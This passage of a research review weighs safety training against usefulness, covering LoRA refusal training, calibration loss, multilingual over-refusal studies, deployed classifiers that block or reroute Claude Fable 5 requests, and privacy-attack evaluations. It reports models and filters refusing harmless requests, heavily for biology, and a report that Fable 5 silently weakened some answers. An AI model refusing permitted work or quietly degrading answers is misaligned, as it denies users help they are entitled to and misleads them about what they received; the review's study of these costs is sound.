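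Xue and Mirzasoleiman expected LoRA, which limits weight changes to a few directions, to be enough for teaching refusals, because earlier researchers had found that one or a few directions inside a model largely control whether it refuses. Full fine-tuning on the short refusals changed the weights in far more directions, with an effective rank of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. To test their expectation, they trained three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the short refusals, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. They saved a copy after every epoch and plotted each copy's reasoning against its safety.

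Full fine-tuning made the models safe but removed much of their reasoning ability. LoRA made them about as safe and left their scores in mathematics, science and coding close to the original. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a little on coding and the 8-billion-parameter model lost a little on AIME, while the smallest model improved slightly. A rank of 1 was sufficient. In the largest model, updating only 16 of the 48 layers, taken from the middle, worked nearly as well as updating all of them.

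Since both methods used the same refusals, the one-sentence thoughts cannot fully explain the loss. A model can evidently learn to think briefly about harmful requests and still do well at mathematics. But the result doesn't show that LoRA would have prevented the loss in s1.1-32B, which was not among the three models. The comparison may also overstate LoRA's advantage, because both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, as Huang and colleagues did. Mou and colleagues used a rate fifty times lower for full fine-tuning and warn that high rates make models forget earlier abilities. Even at the lower rate, one of their models lost 11 points on MATH500.

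### When should low-rank training work?

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result with a simplified model in which each task is a matrix that turns inputs into answers. Training starts from the matrix Θ_base, which performs the old task perfectly, and continues on data for a new task, whose matrix is Θ_ft. The two tasks depend on separate directions of the input, but the new data contain random noise in the old task's directions. The correct answers to the new task don't depend on this noise, so training gradually shrinks the old task's weights to zero. Full fine-tuning ends with zero error on the new task and an error of at least C on the old task, where C is the error of a model that always answers zero.

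LoRA can change only r directions. It uses them first for the new task, where they reduce the error most, and any left over erase part of the old task. If r exceeds the number of directions that the new task needs by Δ, the error on the old task is at most about

C · Δ / D, where D = ‖Θ_base‖_F² / ‖Θ_base‖₂².

D is the sum of the squared entries of Θ_base divided by the square of the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. It measures roughly how many directions the old ability occupies. With three surplus directions, the old task loses at most about 3% of C if D = 100, but could lose all of it if D = 3. The correction's rank can also be too small, because a few directions aren't enough to represent a complicated new task.

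LoRA should therefore work best when the new behaviour is simple and the ability to be preserved is complex. In simulations with D = 1.2, no rank gave low errors on both tasks, while with D = 118.5 a wide range of ranks did. The theory's result for full fine-tuning assumes that training continues until nothing changes. In this simplified model, weak noise erases the old task slowly, so a run that stopped early could learn the new task and keep most of the old one. The theory doesn't give a value of D for a real language model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman assume that it is high for reasoning because reasoning is complex.

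They tested the prediction on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model without reasoning training, on the assumption that following instructions is a simpler ability. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off there. But this model was also much smaller than the other three, and Mou and colleagues found the opposite in larger chat models:

| Model and training | Successful attacks (WildJailbreak) | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
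| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, original | 18.3% | 45.8% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 32.6% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, LoRA | 0.45% | 45.6% |

LoRA kept nearly all of the mathematical ability, but full fine-tuning stopped more attacks, so neither method was better on both measures. Mou and colleagues also tried adding general training data to full fine-tuning, and for the Qwen model, LoRA beat this mixture on all seven of their safety and ability tests. The failure at 1.5 billion parameters therefore can't be a general rule about chat models. The model's size, the tests or the training settings may explain it.

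LoRA doesn't preserve a model's abilities under every kind of training, either. Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA3.1-8B in two stages, first on sample answers and then on pairs of preferred and rejected ones. Its instruction-following score fell from 67.3% to 43.3% with full fine-tuning and to 16.8% with LoRA.

### Losing calibration

A model can keep its accuracy but become less reliable if its confidence no longer indicates when it is right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

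Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared seven pretrained models from the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 families with their released chat versions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points and sometimes improved. Calibration error rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy. Measuring accuracy alone would miss nearly all of this damage. However, the comparison covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining, so safety training may be responsible for only part of it.

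Hu and colleagues also averaged the weights of the pretrained and chat versions at many ratios, which produced frontiers, as it had for Lin and colleagues. For LLaMA3.1-8B, a blend with 90% of the weight on the chat version scored 51.0% on hard reasoning tasks, against 50.7% for the chat version, and cut the calibration error from 0.198 to 0.074. For the two largest Gemma models, the best blends gained more than four points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro. These charts don't measure safety, and in separate tests the models became more toxic as the pretrained version's share increased. A blend that beats the chat model on accuracy and calibration may therefore be worse once safety is included.

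### Two methods from 2026

Xie and colleagues also combined their reworded refusals with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights at lower precision. The scores below are averages for the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model.

| Training | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| Original refusals, full fine-tuning | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| Reworded refusals, full fine-tuning | 48.7 | 96.3 |
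| Original refusals, QLoRA | 58.0 | 38.3 |
| Reworded refusals, QLoRA | 59.2 | 98.7 |

The last row dominates every other except full fine-tuning on the original refusals, which is 0.8 points safer but 41 points worse at reasoning. QLoRA with the original refusals left all three safety scores unchanged, so that run probably changed the model too little to test low-rank training. Each row is a single operating point. Xie and colleagues varied the share of reworded examples from 0 to 100% and found that reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. They charted this against similarity to the original model, not safety, so the chart doesn't give a safety-utility frontier.

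Sun and colleagues change the training steps instead of the data. Their method, OGPSA, uses a few hundred general examples to estimate which changes to the weights would affect helpfulness and truthfulness. It then removes those components from each safety update. If g is the planned update and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors for the protected directions, the model takes the step

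g − U(Uᵀg).

This protects the chosen abilities only approximately, for small steps, and it may not protect abilities that the examples fail to represent.

The main comparison in the OGPSA paper gives one point per method, summarized as an "average gain", the mean percentage change over ten safety and ability tests. For LLaMA3.1-8B trained on sample answers, OGPSA raises this figure from 20.2% to 31.5%. Almost all of the improvement comes from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, on which the model got 2.88% of questions right with OGPSA and 0.72% without it. Because the original model scored only 1.9%, this difference of about two percentage points counts as a gain of 114%. On two of the four safety tests, OGPSA did worse than ordinary training.

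The results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on preferred and rejected answers are more convincing. There OGPSA did better than ordinary training on all four safety tests, and no ability score was more than one point lower. Sun and colleagues also varied how often the method re-estimates the protected directions, which gives a short stretch of a frontier:

| Training | Safety (StrongREJECT) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Dominated? |
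|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.6 | 63.2 | yes |
| OGPSA, every 2 steps | 80.6 | 59.9 | no |
| OGPSA, every 5 steps | 72.6 | 63.4 | no |
| OGPSA, every 10 steps | 65.0 | 61.9 | yes |

Re-estimating every five steps beats ordinary training on both measures, though by only 0.2 points on following instructions. Re-estimating every two steps raises safety by another eight points but lowers instruction-following by three and a half.

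## What does safety cost people who ask harmless questions?

Mathematics and science benchmarks can show that safety training has weakened a model's reasoning, but they mostly miss cases where the model treats a harmless request as dangerous. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests usually still tries to answer a mathematics competition question, because the question doesn't look dangerous. But if a shop owner asks how shoplifters work, the same model may refuse or answer vaguely, even if its benchmark scores haven't changed.

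### Test sets for over-refusal

Researchers measure this loss with requests that look dangerous but are not. *XSTest* (2023) includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, where "kill" means stop a program. One configuration of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, on the grounds that the question was "not meaningful". The paper attributes such refusals to over-sensitivity to particular words. *OR-Bench* (2024) automatically generates large numbers of these harmless requests and counts how many a model refuses. Its hard subset contains the requests closest to the boundary with harmful ones.

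How often a model refuses harmless requests depends heavily on which requests are tested. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, found that Google's Gemma-3-27B refused 1% of requests sampled from OR-Bench, 15% from XSTest and 22% from OR-Bench's hard subset, all in English. These rates are useful for comparing models on the same questions, but they don't estimate how often Gemma refuses harmless requests in daily use, because the test sets consist of questions chosen to provoke refusals. The rates also count any attempt at an answer as a success, however little it contains.

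### Pairs of answers in six languages

Yoon and colleagues compared whole answers, to also capture the loss from thin ones. Their baseline for each of four open models was a version that other developers had altered to remove the refusal behaviour. They drew 100 prompts from each of the three test sets and had GPT-4o translate them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, which made 1,800 prompts in six languages. GPT-5-mini compared the two answers to each prompt twice, with the order reversed the second time, and judged only which was more helpful.

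The paper defines Safety Cost as the altered version's win rate, roughly the share of pairs in which the judge preferred that version. The table shows averages over the three test sets. The Qwen3 figures are for the model's mode without lengthy reasoning.

| Language | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 55.6 |
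| Vietnamese | 51.9 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 44.1 |
| Korean | 53.9 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 43.8 |
| Thai | 48.9 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 45.0 |

In 13 of the 20 comparisons, the cost was higher in the other language than in English. The gap is 16 to 21 points for Gemma, and 12 to 13 points for Qwen2.5 in every language except Chinese. Each figure is based on 300 prompts, so the difference between two figures has a standard error of about four points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain these gaps, but it could explain all of Llama's. For Qwen3, the cost is highest in English. The cost is clearly higher for non-English users in only two of the four models, although Yoon and colleagues conclude that it is consistently higher.

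They also argue that many of these users get weaker protection. They measured protection as the drop in unsafe answers from the altered version of a model to the released one, using a multilingual set of harmful requests. Across Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma, nine of the 15 non-English results show both a smaller drop and a higher cost than in English. But many of the differences in protection are slight. The released Gemma gave unsafe answers to 8.3% of requests in Vietnamese and 5.4% in English, a difference of nine answers if the test had 315 questions, as the percentages imply. Llama's protection was clearly weaker in Vietnamese (16.2% unsafe answers, against 7.9% in English), but its extra cost there was only two points. The clearest cases of weaker protection and of higher cost are therefore in different models.

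Safety training reduced Gemma's unsafe answers by about 78 percentage points in both Chinese and English, but the cost was almost twice as high in Chinese. For Qwen3, Yoon and colleagues suggest that the cost is low outside English because the safety behaviour often fails to activate. The rates of unsafe answers support this only weakly, since the rate was higher in Korean (10.2%) than in English (6.7%) but lower in Chinese (3.5%).

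On the hard prompts, refusals account for much of the difference in cost between languages. Gemma refused 22% of them in English and 53% in Vietnamese, while its altered version refused none in either language. On the other two test sets, refusals explain much less. Qwen2.5 refused 9% of the XSTest prompts in both English and Korean, but the cost was 34.5 in English and 52.0 in Korean, so most of that difference must lie in the answers themselves.

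GPT-4.1 sorted the judge's reasons for its preference in pairs where both versions answered. The most common reasons were that the preferred answer gave more usable information or covered the topic more fully. In one pair about testing security cameras, the safety-trained answer listed ten checks and the other listed fourteen. But two answers from the same model can differ by as much, and the judge's instructions were to reward informative answers. As the paper describes it, the sorting also included pairs that the safety-trained version won.

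A check on length gives stronger evidence of thinner answers. Yoon and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the longer answer was at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter. The average gap between English and the other languages fell from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5. Refusals are usually much shorter than answers, so this filter probably removed most of them. The remaining gap would then come mainly from differences between real answers.

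### Is the win rate really a cost?

Two equally good models would each win about half the pairs, so a cost of 50 means no loss. Eighteen of the 24 figures in the table are below 50. Taken literally, Gemma's cost of 17.5 in English means that safety training made the model far more helpful on harmless questions, because the safety-trained version's win rate was 82.5%.

A more plausible explanation is that removing the refusal behaviour damaged the baseline model. On a set of multilingual exams, the altered version of Gemma averaged 62.2%, against 66.0% for the released model. Qwen3 lost nearly as much, while Llama and Qwen2.5 lost less than one point. But exam scores don't explain the win rates well, because Qwen3's altered version won most of the English pairs despite its lower scores. The table therefore doesn't show how much safety training reduces helpfulness in any one language.

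The differences between languages are more informative, if the damage was similar in each. The altered Gemma lost 2.5 points on the exams in English and 3.0 to 4.8 in the other five languages. A weaker baseline wins fewer pairs, so Gemma's larger losses outside English would make the cost there look smaller than it is. The altered Qwen2.5 lost 2.5 points in English and at most 1.4 elsewhere, which would exaggerate the gap in cost between English and the other languages.

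The most useful check repeated the comparison with 300 ordinary instructions that should not trigger any safety behaviour. On these, the average gap between English and the other languages was 6.2 points for Gemma and almost zero for Qwen2.5. Subtracting these figures from the gaps on the over-refusal prompts leaves about 13 points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen2.5, a better estimate of the extra cost of the safety behaviour in the other languages. Subtracting each language's result on the ordinary instructions would also help to correct the cost measured in that language, but for these instructions the paper reports only the gaps between languages.

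Yoon and colleagues also ran an experiment without altering a model. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, then added 20,000 English safety examples for one copy and 20,000 more ordinary multilingual instructions for the other. The copy without safety data had a win rate of 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in four other languages. The released Qwen3 showed the same pattern, so altering the model probably didn't cause the pattern. The experiment can't confirm the higher costs outside English, because those appeared in Gemma and Qwen2.5. The two copies may also differ in more than safety. If the safety examples were better written, the copy trained on them could give better answers for that reason.

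The judge, GPT-5-mini, was another possible source of error, but it did fairly well when checked. Three native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese, judged about 100 pairs each and gave the same verdict as GPT-5-mini around 77% of the time. When the speaker and the model both picked a winner, they agreed in 88% to 93% of cases. A stronger judge, GPT-5.2, found gaps about two points smaller for Korean and Thai and almost the same gap for Chinese. Translating the answers back into English before judging changed the average win rate by less than one point. No native speaker checked the verdicts in Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai.

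### Filters in deployed systems

A company that runs a model can measure refusals in real traffic. Anthropic screens its Claude models' requests and answers with constitutional classifiers, separate models trained on examples written from a list of what is and isn't allowed. *Exstill* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for the 2025 version. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to answer. For later versions, Anthropic estimates a computation overhead of roughly 1% on one model's traffic. Over a month of another model's traffic, it found that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

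*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design that needs less computing and combines external classifiers with a probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. The paper sets each design to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then compares how many attacks succeed and how much computing each design needs. This makes the comparison fair, because no design can look safer just by refusing more. But when a low-compute screen selects the inputs to a stronger classifier, the stronger one cannot catch what the screen missed.

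OpenAI also uses small classifiers to choose which traffic its slower Safety Reasoner assesses. According to *Exstill*, the company monitors all tool-using work by its Astra model for misaligned behaviour and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed safe completions as an alternative to refusals. The model gives as much help as it safely can, which may mean a partial or general answer. An over-refusal test would count such an answer as a success, so the refusal rate could fall even as answers lose useful detail. Comparing whole answers, as Yoon and colleagues did, is a better way to measure what users lose.

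### How an average hides a small profession

Suppose a service gets a million harmless requests a day, of which 5,000 come from biologists. Its filter makes these mistakes:

| Users | Harmless requests | Wrongly blocked | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 5,000 | 1,500 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 995,000 | 500 | 0.05% |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% |

The company could truthfully report that it blocks one harmless request in 500. But if false alarms are independent, a biologist who makes ten harmless requests has a 97% chance of having at least one blocked, compared with about 0.5% for anyone else who makes ten. Even if the filter blocked every harmless request from biologists, the overall rate would rise only from 0.2% to 0.55%.

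A random sample of traffic won't reliably reveal the problem either. Five thousand requests would include only about 25 from biologists, so the estimate of their false-alarm rate would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. The company would have to sample biologists separately.

Tests by subject show such differences in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the 2025 filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of the harder ones in GPQA. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes while stopping attacks equally well. *Constitutional Classifiers* therefore attributes most of the difference to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult chemistry, a weakness that better classifiers could reduce.

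Models from the same company can also differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests from the same profession. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of biosecurity screening, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of harmless biological sequences, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. For toxins, the refusal rates were 82.8% and 76.4%. Opus 4.8 would therefore obstruct a biologist's harmless work much less than Sonnet 5, while refusing nearly as many toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess none of the sequences, harmful or harmless.

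### When a weaker model answers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a request was flagged, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, usually answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes dangerous requests and counts sessions, which can contain many requests, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It is also an average over all users, so it understates the effect on people who ask about biology and chemistry, because the classifiers were deliberately set to catch most requests on those subjects.

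*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned experiment, shows how unevenly the blocks fell. Its author put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to Fable 5:

| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

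Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The overall block rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects, and a test with only mathematics questions would have given 0%. Fifteen questions per subject is a small sample, but if the true block rate for school biology were below 78%, the chance of all fifteen questions being blocked would be less than 2.5%.

How much a block hurts a user depends on what they get instead. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker model takes over automatically, but programmers who connect to Fable 5 directly get no answer unless they have set up a replacement. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in tests by the company Vals AI, Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.6% when every block counted as a failure. GPQA is thus one science benchmark that does detect the harm from these classifiers, as long as no other model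 answers the blocked questions. Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

A replacement answer is a smaller loss than a refusal, but it can still be worse than the answer Fable 5 would have given. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups contain different tasks, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

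Anthropic has since narrowed the biology filter. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), the company acknowledges that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and says that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The change mainly helps students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5. The whole reduction could have happened without any benefit to professional biologists if they had sent no more than 15% of the biology requests that the old classifier caught.

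False alarms can also increase after launch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks one reported attack method more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The post doesn't give a rate for these extra false alarms. According to the post, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" against missing harmful ones.

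A developer that tests only the model would miss these costs. Anthropic found that Fable 5 itself rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, so most of the burden came from the separate classifiers. Users can miss costs too. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was designed to weaken its answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. A user who got a weakened answer would not know to try another model, and a test that counts refusals would record the answer as a success. Anthropic's help page now lists these requests among those that are visibly rerouted to a weaker model.

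The reported rate also depends on what counts as a false positive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. So if a vaccine researcher loses access to the stronger model for virology, that does not count as a false positive, because Anthropic intends to block such requests. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates in September 2026. The same page advises against using Fable models for professional biology research, and says users pay for biology requests blocked before the model has produced any output.

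## How should the safety side of the chart be measured?

Most safety scores measure how often attacks make a model misbehave or reveal private information. Failed attacks prove only that those particular attacks don't work, so a method can reach the frontier because its testers didn't try hard enough. Testers can also give their attacker advantages that no real attacker has, which may lead developers to give up usefulness for protection that nobody needs.

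### Lower and upper bounds on risk

Suppose 3% of the attacks in a test succeed. A real attacker could use the same attacks and may know better ones, so 3% is a lower bound on what a capable attacker could achieve against the same targets. More testing of the same kind makes the figure more precise but doesn't turn it into an upper bound. If 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%, but a new kind of attack may still work every time.

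Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the output, provides an upper bound. Researchers often test a trained model's privacy with membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker identifies, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly names. If the training method is ε-differentially private, every attack on every record satisfies

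TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR.

This inequality is the definition of differential privacy, with S as the set of models that make the attacker answer "member". At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε = 1 limits the true-positive rate of any attack to 0.27%, including attacks not yet invented. At ε = 8, the bound is almost 300%, so it doesn't limit the true-positive rate at all.

Refusal training, filters and steering normally come with no such guarantee, so a chart of their safety scores compares lower bounds on their risk. To prove that method A is safer than method B, a researcher needs an upper bound on A's risk that is below a lower bound on B's. With only two lower bounds, the method that looks worse may have been tested with a stronger attack.

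### Three ways to make a defence look too safe

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, measured how much the choice of test matters. They rebuilt five methods that might protect training data but offer no formal guarantee, and applied each to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, keeping accuracy at 88% or more. They then measured how many members of the training set an attacker could identify at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

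Earlier evaluations averaged the attacker's success over all records. To show the danger of averaging, Aerni and colleagues describe an absurd defence that publishes whether one particular person is in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. With 50,000 records, the attacker's average success is at most 0.002 percentage points better than chance, even though that person has no privacy. On real models without any defence, the attack identified 4% of members on average, but the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time.

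Measuring that last figure required 20,000 trained models. To run the test with fewer, the researchers planted 500 "canaries", records designed to be about as exposed as the most exposed real ones. Deliberately mislabelled photographs often work as canaries, because a model can learn a wrong label only by memorising it. With canaries, 64 models per defence were enough.

Averages can mislead in the same way for language models. If a filter stops every attack in nine equally large categories of harm and none in a tenth, the average attack success rate is 10%. Adding ten more fully protected categories of the same size to the test halves the average, but an attacker can still use the unprotected one.

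The second problem is using an attack that does not suit the defence. HAMP, one of the five methods, scrambles the confidence scores on which the standard attack relies. That attack identified only 2.1% of members, while one that did not need the scores identified almost three times as many. Even a proof can mislead if it covers only part of the system. Another method, SELENA, comes with a proof that its first stage reveals nothing about a record when queried only on that record. But the full method also queries similar records, and the answers can reveal information about the original one. The standard test found 6.8% of members, and canaries chosen to exploit this gap raised the figure to 52.7%.

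Testers need to know how a language model's protection works and design attacks specifically against that protection. Attacks collected before a filter existed show little about how well it would withstand people who have studied it.

A defence can also look good because it is compared with weak competitors. The usual competitor in privacy research is DP-SGD, a differentially private training method that limits each example's influence on every update and adds noise. None of the original evaluations of the five methods included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy. Researchers had typically kept the noise high enough for a moderate formal guarantee, then compared DP-SGD's accuracy with that of methods that had no guarantee. Aerni and colleagues used newer training techniques and reduced the noise until DP-SGD reached similar accuracy. This made its formal guarantee worthless, with ε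 in the thousands or far higher, but the remaining noise still hindered attacks.

Developers of safety interventions can make the same mistake by comparing a carefully tuned method with a rival method at a single untuned setting. *Constitutional Classifiers++* avoided part of this problem by setting every design to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations.

### How a weak test reverses the order

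The table gives the share of members that the attacker identified in each test. The stronger test uses canaries and, where the researchers had one, an attack adapted to the defence. The accuracy figures are from the standard test. Accuracy was at most 0.6 points lower in the stronger test.

| Method | Accuracy | Standard test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
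| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DFKD (trains the final model on synthetic images) | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| RelaxLoss (limits how closely the model fits its data) | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| MoCo (learns mainly from unlabelled images) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
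| SimCLR (learns mainly from unlabelled images) | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |

In the standard test, DFKD dominates the high-accuracy version of DP-SGD because it is more accurate and leaks less. In the stronger test, DFKD leaks more than seven times as much as DP-SGD. It is only about one percentage point more accurate, so most people who care about privacy would now choose DP-SGD. The rest of the chart changes as well. DFKD dominates six of the other nine rows in the standard test, but SELENA dominates DFKD in the stronger test.

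The stronger test also shows that a small gain in accuracy can greatly reduce privacy. Raising DP-SGD's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.9% increased the leakage from 9.5% to 63.2%, although the same change looks harmless in the standard test.

These results come from one set of photographs, and the tests were not equally strong. For MoCo and SimCLR, the stronger test let the attacker see inside the model, so part of the increase comes from extra access. Aerni and colleagues had specially adapted attacks for some of the methods but knew of none that beat the standard attack on DP-SGD, though a better one may exist. Rearranging the inequality gives ε ≥ ln(TPR/FPR), so the 9.5% result implies that ε is at least about 4.6 for the high-accuracy version. The formal analysis gives an upper bound of more than 100 million, and the true value could be anywhere between these bounds. DP-SGD's lead over the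 other methods has therefore been shown only for known attacks.

### Can a test be too severe?

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that such tests overstate the danger and lead developers to sacrifice accuracy unnecessarily. They reviewed 13 published attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and asked whether each would threaten a realistic model.

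| Condition | Threshold | How many met it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not overfit | accuracy on training data at most 10 points above accuracy on new data | 10 of 37 combinations with enough information |
| The model is good enough to deploy | accuracy within 5% of the best known | 12 of 50 combinations with enough information |
| The attack is reliable | at least 95% of the records it names are members | 16 of 61 combinations |
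| The attack is affordable | at most one additional model to train, and a fairly cheap procedure | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all four conditions at once. The reliability condition depends on how many candidates are members in the first place. If p is that share, the proportion of correct accusations is

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR).

Jebreel and colleagues assume that 10% of the candidates are members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack then needs a true-positive rate of at least 17% to be right about 95% of the records it labels as members. On the canaries, the attacks on all five methods without guarantees reach this rate, but those on the medium- and high-accuracy versions of DP-SGD do not. So Aerni and colleagues found attacks that are reliable by their critics' standard, at least for the most exposed records. But if only 1% of the candidates are members,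 even an attack that finds every member at the same false-positive rate is right about only 91% of the records it labels as members. The experiments also fail two of the other conditions, because the defended models are not accurate enough to count as competitive and the attacks needed dozens of additional models.

Jebreel and colleagues add a more basic objection. If a hospital trains a model on the records of some of its HIV patients, an attacker who learns that someone's record was included also learns the diagnosis. But if the data cover only part of the population, the matching record may belong to somebody else with the same known characteristics, so the person can plausibly deny being in the data. If the data cover everybody, membership is no secret. The argument doesn't apply to a complete register of patients, which includes every patient, although outsiders don't know who they are.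 Deniability also gives little protection against an attacker who knows enough details to identify one person, though Jebreel and colleagues consider such an attacker unrealistic.

If Jebreel and colleagues are right that the danger is small, protection reduces accuracy for little benefit. In the table of defences above, the high-accuracy version of DP-SGD is about three points less accurate than the undefended model, and they warn that in medicine even a 1% drop can have serious consequences. They advise developers not to use such protection unless the training data meet strict conditions for disclosure. That advice goes further than their evidence. Their review shows that published attacks have not demonstrated a threat under realistic conditions, but many of the experiments never tested those conditions, and the review does not establish an upper limit on what a better attack could do.

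Their conclusions cover models that classify or predict, and they leave language models to future work, noting that generative models are known to memorise and leak training data. The general warning still applies to tests of harmful requests. Testers overstate the present risk if they give the attacker access to the weights of a model that users can reach only through a website, or if they count a useless answer as a success. A developer who responds by tightening a filter then makes the model less useful to people with harmless questions, such as biologists. The weight given to the strongest attacker should depend on the harm. One capable attacker is enough when the harm is a weapon that could kill thousands, but typical use matters more for insults or bad advice.

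### What a risk measure should do

Critics and defenders of a test can argue indefinitely if each chooses the definition of risk that suits their conclusion. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, by researchers at or working with the US Census Bureau, therefore sets out 13 requirements before comparing any measures. No measure can meet them all, because one requirement is to support unlimited accurate analyses, which amounts to publishing the confidential data. Several of the others have rough counterparts for language models:

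| Requirement for a privacy measure | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|
| Consider attackers who know how the protection works | Use attacks designed for the particular filter or training method |
| Treat an uninformative release as almost no risk | Don't count an answer that gives the attacker nothing useful |
| Limit the joint risk of several releases from the risk of each | Measure what an attacker can assemble from several answers |
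| Cover attackers with different knowledge | Test what beginners and experts can each achieve |
| Show what happens if the assumptions about attackers are wrong | Report results for several levels of access and numbers of attempts |

Differential privacy meets the requirement on joint risk because the ε values of separate releases can be added to bound their combined risk. Two releases with ε = 1 have a combined ε of at most 2. Attack success rates can't be added this way, because several answers that look harmless separately may be dangerous together.

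The requirement about uninformative releases favours the counterfactual approach. For a language model, this would mean comparing what the same attacker can do with and without the model. An answer that repeats a textbook adds nothing for somebody who owns the textbook. But the Census paper warns against considering only well-informed attackers. A company that already holds most people's addresses and purchases would learn little from a file of them, while a prying neighbour might learn a lot. Similarly, a model's answer that adds nothing for an expert may help a beginner considerably.

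### How far current safety tests fall short

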